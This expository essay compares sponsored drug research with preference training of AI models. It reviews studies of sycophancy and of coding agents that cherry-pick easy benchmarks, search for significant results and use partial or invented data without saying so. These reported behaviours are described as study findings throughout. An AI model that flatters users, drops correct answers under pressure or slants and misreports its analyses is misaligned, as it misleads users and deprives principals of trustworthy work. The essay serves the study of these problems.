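The average of U^(N−1) is 1/N if there are no ties, so this is again a covariance divided by an average weight, but here the weight depends only on an answer's rank. If every agreeing answer scores higher than every correction, by however little, the system returns a correction only when all N answers are corrections. If each answer has a 40% chance of agreeing, the chance that the system returns an agreeing answer is 1 − 0.6^N, which is 64% for two answers, 87% for four and 98% for eight.

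Real scores overlap, which weakens the effect. If each group's scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages were still 0.5 apart, choosing the higher-scoring of two answers would raise agreement from 40% to only about 47%.

Best-of-N sampling, where a system generates several answers and returns the one that scores best, is similar to selective publication, where a company runs several trials and publishes the most favourable one. Neither requires altering the selected result, but readers would judge it differently if they saw the ones left out.

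### How the judges' bias enters the reward

The optimisation step can only amplify a preference that is already in the scores. Shapira and colleagues look for the source of that preference in mixed pairs, their term for comparisons that judges make between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. The reward model can't learn from other pairs which kind of answer judges like better.

For each mixed pair, the judges' preference can be expressed as log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that they choose the agreeing answer. An even chance gives zero. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the judges correctly and the developer has unlimited data, the average of these log-odds equals the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers. A positive average means that gentle optimisation will increase agreement.

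Judges' choices may not fit the formula, for instance if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the judges lean towards agreement by 0.32 but the fitted reward slightly favours correction. They prove that this reversal can't happen once the judges' bias is large enough compared with the reward model's errors.

The average gap is a reliable guide only when optimisation is weak. As β grows, the highest-scoring answers of each kind matter more. The table shows three invented cases, each starting from 40% agreement.

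| Scores | Average gap in favour of agreement | Agreement at β = 1 | Agreement at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing answers 0.5, corrections 0 | 0.5 | 52% | 83% |
| The same, but one agreeing answer in ten scores −7 | −0.25 | 50% | 82% |
| Agreeing answers 1, corrections 0, but one correction in twenty scores 3 | 0.85 | 48% | 0.4% |

In the second case, the reward favours correction on average because a few agreeing answers are terrible. Training removes those and keeps the more presentable ones, so agreement still doubles. The third case, which has the same structure as an example in the paper, is more encouraging because a few excellent corrections eventually beat everything else. Judges who strongly reward excellent corrections could therefore do more to prevent sycophancy than judges who mildly prefer correction in general.

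Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) examined human preference data and found that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's views. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons. A person judging the answers may find an agreeing answer more supportive, even without sharing the user's belief. Or they may hold the same mistaken belief and think the agreeing answer is correct.

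They conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, because that person is the most likely to share the question's mistake. If they are right, a developer could reduce the bias by having other people judge the answers, although sympathetic strangers might still prefer the kinder answer.

### Do real reward models favour agreement?

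Shapira and colleagues tested this by adding a user's mistaken guess to general-knowledge questions. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the model has already answered and the user replies that the answer doesn't seem right.

For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. Public reward models then scored all 128. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average score. The figure was similar for three reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

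These reward models favoured the correction on most of the prompts. Training on such a reward could make a model more accurate on most questions but more sycophantic on a large minority.

Shapira and colleagues next tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They sorted the prompts by whether agreeing or correcting answers had scored higher, then used best-of-N on answers that a different model wrote without being told to agree or correct. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others. They also compared one model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it was more sycophantic afterwards.

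The prediction was fairly safe, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and chose the answers. The test still shows that a gap measured on made-to-order answers carries over to answers a model writes by itself. The comparison before and after training addresses our question more directly, but it involves only one pair of models.

A more serious problem is that the experiment did not control for length or tone. Answers written to support a user may be warmer or more confident than answers written to correct one, so the reward models may have been rewarding style rather than agreement. This matters less for the selection argument, because training will increase agreement as long as agreement and a rewarded style occur together. But if a model's ordinary corrections are as warm as its agreement, the real gap in scores could be smaller than the measured one. Some of the prompts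 were also odd, such as one asking for the model's favourite colour, where it is unclear what would count as a mistaken guess.

Leading developers also often use larger, private reward models, so the 30–40% figure can't be assumed to apply to ChatGPT or Claude. The experiment supports the mechanism and shows that the necessary gap is common in at least some existing reward models.

### Selection needs variety

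Both kinds of selection need variation to choose from. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, the company's money has no selective effect if all the researchers use the same method. In the formula for training, the covariance includes the share of answers that agree times the share that don't, and this product is zero if the model always agrees or never does. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training will hardly make a model more sycophantic if it is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes.

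This is true for moderate optimisation, but the protection can be fragile. In the table, the reward gap stays at 0.5 and only how often the original model agrees changes.

| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 7% | 60% |
| 10% | 15% | 45% | 94% |
| 40% | 52% | 83% | 99% |

With strong enough selection pressure, a tendency that appears in one answer in a hundred becomes the usual behaviour. In practice, training uses a limited sample of answers, so a very rare kind of answer might never come up. Still, a model that is nearly sure of the truth is safe only if the developer stops training early enough.

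We would therefore expect less sycophancy about well-known facts than about matters of judgement. A capable model may be practically certain that muscle does not turn into fat, but it could probably give several different opinions of a user's business plan, and training that rewards praise would select the more flattering ones.

Uniformity is not a good remedy, however. Holman and Bruner draw their researchers' methods from around the true success rates, so when the methods are identical, they are all correct. In real life, a whole field may share a bad method. If every cardiologist had judged the drugs by how well they suppressed irregular heartbeats, the companies would have had no need to select anyone, and there might have been less pressure to run CAST. Likewise, a model that agrees with every false claim has no variety left in its responses.

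### Has anyone made this comparison before?

Nobody appears to have compared industrial selection with preference training in full. The closest work is *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* by Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), which applies Holman and Bruner's idea to technology companies that fund research on their own products. The paper argues that a company can support sincere researchers whose views suit it, and that the funding then helps them gain prestigious posts and spread their approach.

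Bak-Coleman and colleagues give research on misinformation as an example. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted studies of labels and "nudges" that discourage users from sharing bad content. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think this directs attention to users' behaviour and away from the design of the platforms. The studies may be sound. But the article uses examples to support an argument and does not measure how much funding shifted the field. It also concerns research about AI and social media, not how a model learns to answer.

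Other parts of the comparison come from separate work. Frank shows that Price's equation covers many learning algorithms as well as natural selection, and Shapira and colleagues derive the covariance formula for preference training. Neither discusses sponsored research, so combining the three is an inference, and it is weaker in some places than in others.

### The person who rewards may be the one misled

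When a drug company funds mistaken research, the research usually misleads other people, but in preference training the person who rewards a false answer can also be the one it misleads. A user who believes that muscle turns into fat may reward a model for confirming this false belief and then continue to hold it.

Such a user often means well and would change the rating if they noticed the mistake. But someone who rates an answer a minute after reading it has had no chance to act on it and see what happens, so the harm that should lead users to reward candour often comes after they have given the rating.

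Rules against conflicts of interest would therefore leave part of the problem unsolved. A judge with no stake in the answer may still share the user's misconception and, in good faith, reward answers that repeat it. The developer would need judges who know more than the user or who check the facts before choosing.

### Training changes the model

Company funding made Morganroth more influential without changing his methods, and Lown's views also stayed the same. The field still had people who could say the drugs might be dangerous, even if they had less money and a smaller audience.

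Preference training changes the model itself. The ideal formula treats each question separately and only makes some answers more common, but real training adjusts parameters that affect answers to every question. A reward for agreeing about muscle and fat might make the model more agreeable about tax or medicine, where no judge has compared answers. Rewards for good corrections on some questions could also make the model more willing to correct users on others.

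Frank's mathematics covers algorithms that adjust a single set of parameters. As the variation in a population shrinks towards zero, the selection term becomes a step along the slope of performance, the kind developers use to train neural networks. So there is a mathematical basis for moving from selection among many things to changes in one thing, but we can't use it to predict which general habits a particular model will learn.

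Different habits can earn the same reward. One model might agree with users because it has learned to defer to them, and another because it has learned that confident, upbeat answers score well. The two could look identical in training, but if a user later asks for harsh criticism, the first might give it and the second might not. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the general point that similar behaviour in training can lead to radically different results afterwards, depending on what motivated it. The post adds that this way of thinking leaves out how a model's own reflection might change its motives.

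The medical case is simpler in this respect because companies chose researchers for their methods, and a researcher who preferred surrogate outcomes in one trial would probably prefer them in the next. Even so, a researcher's methods can change, as Winkle's did when he saw signs of danger.

### Asking the same question twice

Nobody can rerun a drug trial with the same patients and a different sponsor. Oostrom's comparison of trials that tested the same two drugs under different funders is about as close as anyone has come, but it still has to account for differences in timing and trial size, and for missing studies.

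The experiment is easy to run on a language model. A researcher can ask whether muscle turns into fat, ask again with the user's guess attached, and repeat each version many times. Only the guess differs between the two prompts, so if the rates of correct answers differ by more than chance would explain, the guess must be the cause. Sycophancy researchers commonly use this design. They can also ask a model the same questions before and after preference training, as Shapira and colleagues did, to see whether training increased the difference.

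This is a big advantage over medicine, where researchers have still not settled, after thirty years, how much of the funding effect sponsors cause. But changing the user's view reveals only bias that depends on that view. If a model favours the company that built it in every conversation, its responses to both versions of the prompt will contain the same bias, and comparing them won't reveal it. To detect that bias, researchers would need to compare how the model treats its developer and similar companies, or compare models from different developers, which brings back some of the problems of comparing trials with different sponsors.

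## Does training on human approval make models flatter their users?

AI models often endorse what their users say or do when they should object, and users tend to like this. Many researchers have concluded that preference training causes sycophancy by rewarding it. Studies from the second half of 2026 make that explanation look incomplete, at least for small open models, where it is easiest to check.

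### What flattering answers do to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on messages in which people described something they had done or might do. Another language model recorded whether each answer endorsed the action.

- On 3,027 requests for advice, human answers endorsed the action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher, which seems to mean percentage points, since the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human figure.
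- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models endorsed the action in 51% of cases. The human rate is zero by construction, because the researchers chose posts where the forum had voted against the writer.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the rate was 47%.

The first and last figures count only answers that clearly took a side. A typical model took a side on 885 of the 3,027 advice requests, so the models gave endorsements in fewer than half of all cases.

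The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, recording its analysis plans in advance. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute taken from the forum and read an answer that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model that did one or the other.

Participants who got the flattering answers rated themselves more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real conflicts. They were also less willing to apologise or make changes, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

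Yet they rated the flattering answers 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair". In one experiment that varied tone separately, a warmer style didn't raise the quality ratings, so people do seem to like the agreement itself. This partly answers the doubt that agreeing answers in Shapira and colleagues' reward-model experiment may have scored well only because they were friendlier.

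The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic. In the real conflicts, the model had only one side of the story, so some of its agreement may have been deserved. Cheng and colleagues also measured the effects right after the conversation, before participants had time to reconsider, but developers usually collect immediate ratings too.

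### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including new ways to use memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

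Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of the expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to release the new version based on the users' response. It finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. It changed the model's instructions that night and started restoring the old version on Monday.

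OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

This is the best real-world evidence that approval can make a model flatter people, because the reward included users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Approval also influenced the decision to release the model, so that check shared the bias of the training. But the company calls its explanation an early assessment, and it has not published a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs signal. A reward can also restrain sycophancy, as the older signal apparently did.

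### The case against preference data

The usual explanation comes largely from a 2023 Anthropic study, which found sycophancy in all five assistants it tested, from three companies. For example, the assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answer.

The researchers then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But the effects were modest, with no single feature changing an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and being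 more truthful also raised that chance.

Next, the researchers tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time. The researchers had used a reward model to pick each flattering answer from 4,096 attempts, which gave those answers an advantage.

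Optimising against these scores had mixed results. Two forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but choosing the best of up to 32 answers made two forms less common. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so Anthropic inferred that earlier training probably contributed. Later papers often repeated the claim about preferences without this qualification, and few compared the effect of preferences with that of earlier training.

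### Testing each stage of training

Most companies release only the finished model, so outsiders can't tell when in training a habit appeared. For *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues used three models whose developers also publish the intermediate versions and most of the training data. They ran three tests on each version, measuring how often it abandons a right answer when the user argues against it, how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, and how much it flatters people who ask for personal advice. The table gives the scores in per cent.

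| Test | Model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a right answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
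| Flatters in personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, but the average change across all nine was only about +0.3 points. Supervised fine-tuning raised the score on personal advice much more, by 27 to 35 points.

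Yang and colleagues emphasise that the models already had at least 92% of their later sycophancy score before preference training began. In some cases, this figure understates the effect of preference training. The 92% comes from Tülu 3 on the opinion test. A neutral model would side with the user half the time on this test, and the pre-trained model already scored 72%. The score then rose by 20 points, of which preference training added seven, more than a third.

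The largest late increase is also hard to explain as an effect of training on human approval. OLMo 3 gained almost 12 points on the opinion test in its final stage, which the paper describes as reinforcement learning on checkable rewards.

The team found a pattern in each model's internal activity that occurs when it agrees, and measured how strongly samples of the training data activated it. Examples from supervised fine-tuning and preference training scored about the same on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many supervised fine-tuning examples. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning. The number of examples is only a rough guide to their influence, however, because preference training teaches from the difference between two answers. In all three models' preference data, the chosen answers activated the pattern more than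 the rejected ones.

These results don't rule out human approval as a cause of flattery, because it may have shaped the training data. Stronger models wrote much of the supervised fine-tuning data, and those models had already been through preference training. A new model that imitates their answers could learn to flatter without being rewarded for it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but can't test it, because the stronger models' developers keep their methods private.

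People also did not choose most of the preferred answers in these models' data. For Tülu 3, a GPT model judged the pairs. For OLMo 3, GPT-4.1 judged about half, and most of the rest had no judge because the developers counted a large model's answer as better than a small model's. The comparison is therefore good evidence about preference training as developers of open models now practise it, but weaker evidence about the effects of human approval.

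### Flattery from pairs that contain none

The half of OLMo 3's data without a judge matters a great deal. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the model factual questions that it answered correctly, then challenged it with messages such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

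The researchers looked for examples in the data that might have taught this and found none. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and in most of those the user was asking for missing information. When only one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, it was preferred in just 10.6% of cases, so the labels, if anything, discouraged agreement with falsehoods.

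The difference arose because the developers had used Qwen3-32B to write the preferred answers and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B to write the rejected ones. When challenged, the larger model gives up correct answers 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on thousands of such pairs makes a model behave more like the larger model and less like the smaller one, apparently even in ways that none of the pairs show.

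Blank and colleagues checked this by swapping the labels. The model gave way 35% of the time when trained on the original pairs from these two writers, but 0.6% of the time when the small model's answers were marked as better. Across 15 pairs of writers, the ratio of the two writers' rates of giving way predicted the trained model's rate fairly well. Tülu 3 became slightly less sycophantic when trained on its own preference data, but its rate of sycophancy more than doubled when the researchers had the two Qwen models rewrite the answers.

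This is a controlled experiment, so it shows cause and effect more convincingly than a comparison of successive model versions can, but it covers only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy. It also shows that preference training can make a model more sycophantic even when no judge, human or automated, has preferred flattery.

### Holding an answer and being pushed off it

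Preference training raised sycophancy in the same OLMo 3 model by 20 points in one study and about three in the other, but the studies used very different tests. In the study with the smaller increase, the user proposed a specific wrong answer and backed it with invented arguments and citations, and the model already gave way about 60% of the time before preference training. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that researchers measure sycophancy in ways that are hard to compare.

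In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) think much of the disagreement comes from confusing two quantities. The first is the lead, which is how firmly a model holds its answer, measured as the log-odds of that answer against a particular rival. The second is the push, which is how far a user's suggestion shifts those log-odds. The model can switch to the rival only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

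Suppose a model's own answer has a lead of 2 over the user's, and the user's suggestion has a push of 3. The model switches to the user's answer. If further training raises the lead to 6, the same push no longer changes the answer. A test that counts switches would show less sycophancy, even though the user's opinion influences the model as much as before.

The team applied this to 13 versions of models from five families, using multiple-choice questions. When the suggestion came in the same message as the question, even models that had only been pre-trained shifted their answers towards it. They shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who is usually wrong, and this difference mostly remained after later training. This kind of deference comes from pre-training, and some of it is sensible, because a professor's opinion is evidence.

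The pattern was different when the user objected to an answer in conversation. After the reply "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pre-trained models mostly kept their correct answers. The finished models dropped more than half of the correct answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. They gave way even more often when the user named another answer. In that case OLMo 2, an older relative of OLMo 3, abandoned all of its firmest correct answers. The objection added only the user's opinion, so giving way is much harder to defend here as learning from evidence.

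Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* that models already gave way after supervised fine-tuning when a user objected without giving a reason. Preference training then reduced this tendency in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2. Pre-trained models generally gave way much less than finished ones, but that comparison can't separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning from that of preference training.

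Most of the models Yao and colleagues tested have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers repeated some measurements on models of up to 72 billion and found similar results for firmness and push, but they don't report doing so for conversations. Leading commercial models may behave differently, especially those that reason at length before answering. The method also uses only the letter of a multiple-choice answer, so it can't show how a model would respond to someone's business plan.

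### When the user is right

A model isn't flattering a user when it agrees that the Earth orbits the Sun. Many tests of opinions and advice have no correct answer, so they can count deserved agreement as sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used a language model to grade whether each user's claim deserved agreement and how much the answer agreed with it. The grades matched human judgements about 92% of the time on two sets of test cases.

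They applied this to three sets of human preferences. The gap in the table, in percentage points, is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The last two columns give the same gap for particular kinds of claim.

| Dataset | Who compared the answers | Overall gap | User right about a fact | User wrong about a moral or personal matter |
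|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers judging as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors judging answers to their own questions | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In two of the datasets, judges favoured agreement more when the user was right about a fact than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, which suggests that people don't reward flattery indiscriminately. *ELEPHANT* (2025) had earlier found a similarly uneven pattern in 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

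Chatbot Arena is the worrying exception. Its users judge answers to their own questions, and they favoured agreement most strongly when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that the bias would be strongest when the person asking is also the judge. The result fits that conjecture, although the three datasets differ in many other ways. It also fits the experiments in which people preferred a model that took their side in a quarrel.

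Even the modest gaps may matter. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of comparisons, excluding ties, and the covariance formula shows how strong optimisation can turn a preference of that size into a model's usual behaviour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these datasets, so their audit can't show whether this happens. The more agreeable answers may also have won for another reason, such as being better written.

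Automated judges need written instructions, which can introduce bias. The team picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble, such as supportiveness, and asked Claude, without mentioning sycophancy, to write scoring guides for them. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on guides that stressed these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than one trained on guides that stressed the opposite, and about two points more often than one trained with a neutral judge. Twenty values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

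The largest effect in the study came from putting a one-paragraph profile of the user in front of the question, without any training. This raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 commercial and open models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Because the profiles were synthetic, the result measures how sensitive the models are to them, not how often real users get flattered.

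Without a profile, the 14 models agreed inappropriately at rates from 0.2% to 48%. Developers of assistants like these commonly use some form of preference training, so such training evidently doesn't make flattery inevitable.

### If the bias comes in with the data

At the start, we proposed testing the analogy with industry funding by comparing a model before and after preference training. Results from the three open models give the analogy little support. Most of their sycophancy predated preference training, which lowered the score as often as it raised it. There is more support from the GPT-4o update, where users' approval went directly into the reward, and from Claude 2, where part of the reward came from human comparisons, though neither case isolates approval as the cause.

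If flattery comes mainly from developers' choice of training data, the user is a poor counterpart to the sponsor, who both makes the choices about a trial and gains from them. Yang and colleagues suggest that AI companies similarly benefit from their choices, because flattered users keep coming back. In that case, the developer is more like the sponsor, and the user is more like the doctor who trusts the trial.

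But the motive is much less clear than in medicine. A company that tests its drug against a low dose of a rival's can see that this favors its own drug. The developers of OLMo 3 presumably used the larger Qwen model because it writes better answers, and nothing suggests they knew it also gave in more easily. If developers often introduce sycophancy by accident in this way, many would probably be glad to remove it once someone pointed it out.

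The nearest medical parallel may be the newcomers in Holman and Bruner's simulation, who pick up a bias by copying productive researchers. OpenAI describes fine-tuning its models on ideal answers written by people "or existing models". If people's approval made the older models agreeable, newer models can learn to be agreeable by imitating them. Having more careful people judge the answers would then leave part of the bias in place.

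As with sponsored trials, checking examples one at a time would not catch this, because each of OLMo 3's pairs looks harmless. The developers could have found the problem by testing the two models that wrote the answers before using them. Outsiders could find it only because OLMo 3's data are public. They don't have that data for ChatGPT and Claude, just as a doctor who has the journals may not have the FDA's files.

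## Do AI models slant the work they do and report for a principal?

An AI model that runs a study for someone can choose an easy test, pick the analysis after seeing the results, or overstate the outcome in its report, much as a drug company can. Many models now do such work as agents, writing and running code by themselves, sometimes for days. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) reports that in a survey from early 2026, 20% of quantitative social scientists regularly used coding agents, and the share among economists was 39%.

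Experiments have found plenty of slanted work by these agents, with at least three possible causes. The model may have learned in training that people approve of favourable results, it may lack the skill to do better, or it may be following instructions in its prompt. A model that lacks skill should make mistakes in all directions, including some that disappoint its principal. A model that is following instructions should stop slanting its work when the instruction is removed. If the cause is reward for pleasing people, the model should lean towards what the principal seems to want even without an instruction, and preference training should make it lean further. Reward and instruction-following are hard to separate completely, because judges also reward models for following instructions.

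### Easy tests and weak baselines

Machine learning researchers usually test a new method on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, and compare it with a baseline, an existing method it should beat. An easy benchmark or a weak baseline can make a poor method look good, just as comparing a poor drug with a low dose of its rival can make the drug look good.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two automated research systems on an invented puzzle, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. They made 20 benchmarks across five levels of difficulty, gave them random names, and asked each system to choose four. When The AI Scientist v2 saw only the names, it chose evenly across the five levels. When it also saw the best previous score on each benchmark, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18.0% to 47.1%. The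 other system, Agent Laboratory, chose the first four benchmarks on the list in 82.4% of its selections, regardless of their order.

The AI Scientist may have chosen benchmarks with high previous scores because it took the scores as a sign of quality. Those choices look like a preference for easy tests, but high scores also make the baseline hard to beat, so a system seeking an impressive win should have avoided those benchmarks. Agent Laboratory's habit of picking whatever comes first looks like poor judgement, since nobody gains from it. Both systems also sometimes used only part of the data, or made up new data, without mentioning it in the paper. The logs show that in at least one case the system did this to save time.

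These 2025 systems were built on models that are now old. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about controlling a language model's character traits, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as if for a leading conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

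The reviewers' complaints would be familiar to a reader of drug trials. In the first paper, the traits looked hand-picked and the datasets were small, and one reviewer, David Africa, wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work, which the other reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

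However, the mistakes didn't make the agent's ideas look good. It started with ambitious claims and dropped them when its experiments failed. In the first project it gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. A company designing a trial to sell a drug would be unlikely to run that comparison. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. Seven of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey question beforehand had expected cherry-picking.

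Lack of skill, specifically poor judgement, seems to be the best explanation here, since the agents handled the engineering well. But the agents also sent drafts to several automated reviewers, gave too much weight to the most lenient, and cited its recommendation to accept in their final reports, which is some evidence against that explanation. There were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, but the agent's own automated reviews never recommended acceptance either.

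### Searching for a significant result

Gunsilius and colleagues gave four coding agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". An analyst who fixed one test in advance would get a significant result 5% of the time. The agents reported a significant result 54% to 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. A researcher who tested independent outcomes and reported the best one would need about 15 outcomes to reach 54% and about 41 to reach 88%.

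Some agents adjusted their p-values to account for running several tests. This did not fix the problem, because they had looked at the data before deciding which tests to count.

Researchers can reset an agent and run it again on different data, which they can't do with a company's statistician. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure how much an agent's choice depends on the results. They rerun it on many random subsets of the data and record how often it picks the same analysis. They then compare this with how often it does so on the favourable subsets, where that analysis gives a p-value at least as small as the original:

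λ = (how often the agent picks the analysis on favourable subsets) / (how often it picks it overall)

If there is no real effect, then by Bayes's rule the chance of such a small p-value, given that the agent picked the analysis, is λ times the original p-value. For example, if an agent reports p = 0.03 from an analysis it picks on 60% of favourable subsets but only 30% of all subsets, λ is 60/30 = 2 and the corrected p-value is 0.06, which is no longer significant.

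When asked for the most statistically compelling result in data from a minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used one analysis throughout. In data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it picked an analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

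A λ of 1 does not prove that an analysis is fair. An agent that always picked the comparison most likely to suit its client, without looking at the results, would also score 1. For the same reason, the measure would not detect the bias of a company that always tests its drug against a weak rival.

Obedience could explain most of the false findings, since the prompt asked for something compelling and there was nothing to find. It explains GPT-6-Luna's behaviour less well, because that model was trying not to search. That behaviour could be due to a lack of skill, since results may be hard to ignore once seen. The experiments did not compare models before and after preference training, so they can't show whether rewarding models for pleasing people contributed.

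Agents refuse some requests of this kind. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Asher and colleagues gave two coding agents the data from four political science studies that had found little or no effect. When the researchers asked directly for significant results, the agents refused and called it scientific misconduct. When they described the search for such results as a way to report uncertainty, the agents tried many analyses and produced inflated results, especially where the study's design left a lot of room for choice. It seems the agents had learned to recognise the practice only under one description.

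### A hint compared with an instruction

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) came close to running the test proposed at the start, which gives a model the same task with and without a hint of what its principal hopes to find. They ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already tested with the same data.

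They then added an anti-immigration researcher's prior views to the prompt. The agents changed their methods, but their average estimates and conclusions stayed about the same. Human researchers with such views had chosen methods that shifted their estimates, so on this task the agents were less biased than people.

An explicit instruction to look for supporting results, by contrast, raised the share of Claude Code's runs that declared the hypothesis supported from 10% to 90%, while its estimates hardly changed. Analysts need some rule for turning many estimates into a verdict, such as requiring four out of six to be negative and significant. Claude Code left its rule out under the new prompt rather than loosening it. Cochrane found a similar gap between results and conclusions in medicine, where the two agree less often in sponsored papers than in others.

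This is the strongest evidence so far that slanted analysis comes from obedience, because a model that had learned to please should have responded to the hint as well. But it comes from only one dataset, and 20 runs could easily miss a modest effect. The agents could search the web, where they might have found the published answer. A researcher's political views are a weaker signal than a client's statement that the company needs this result.

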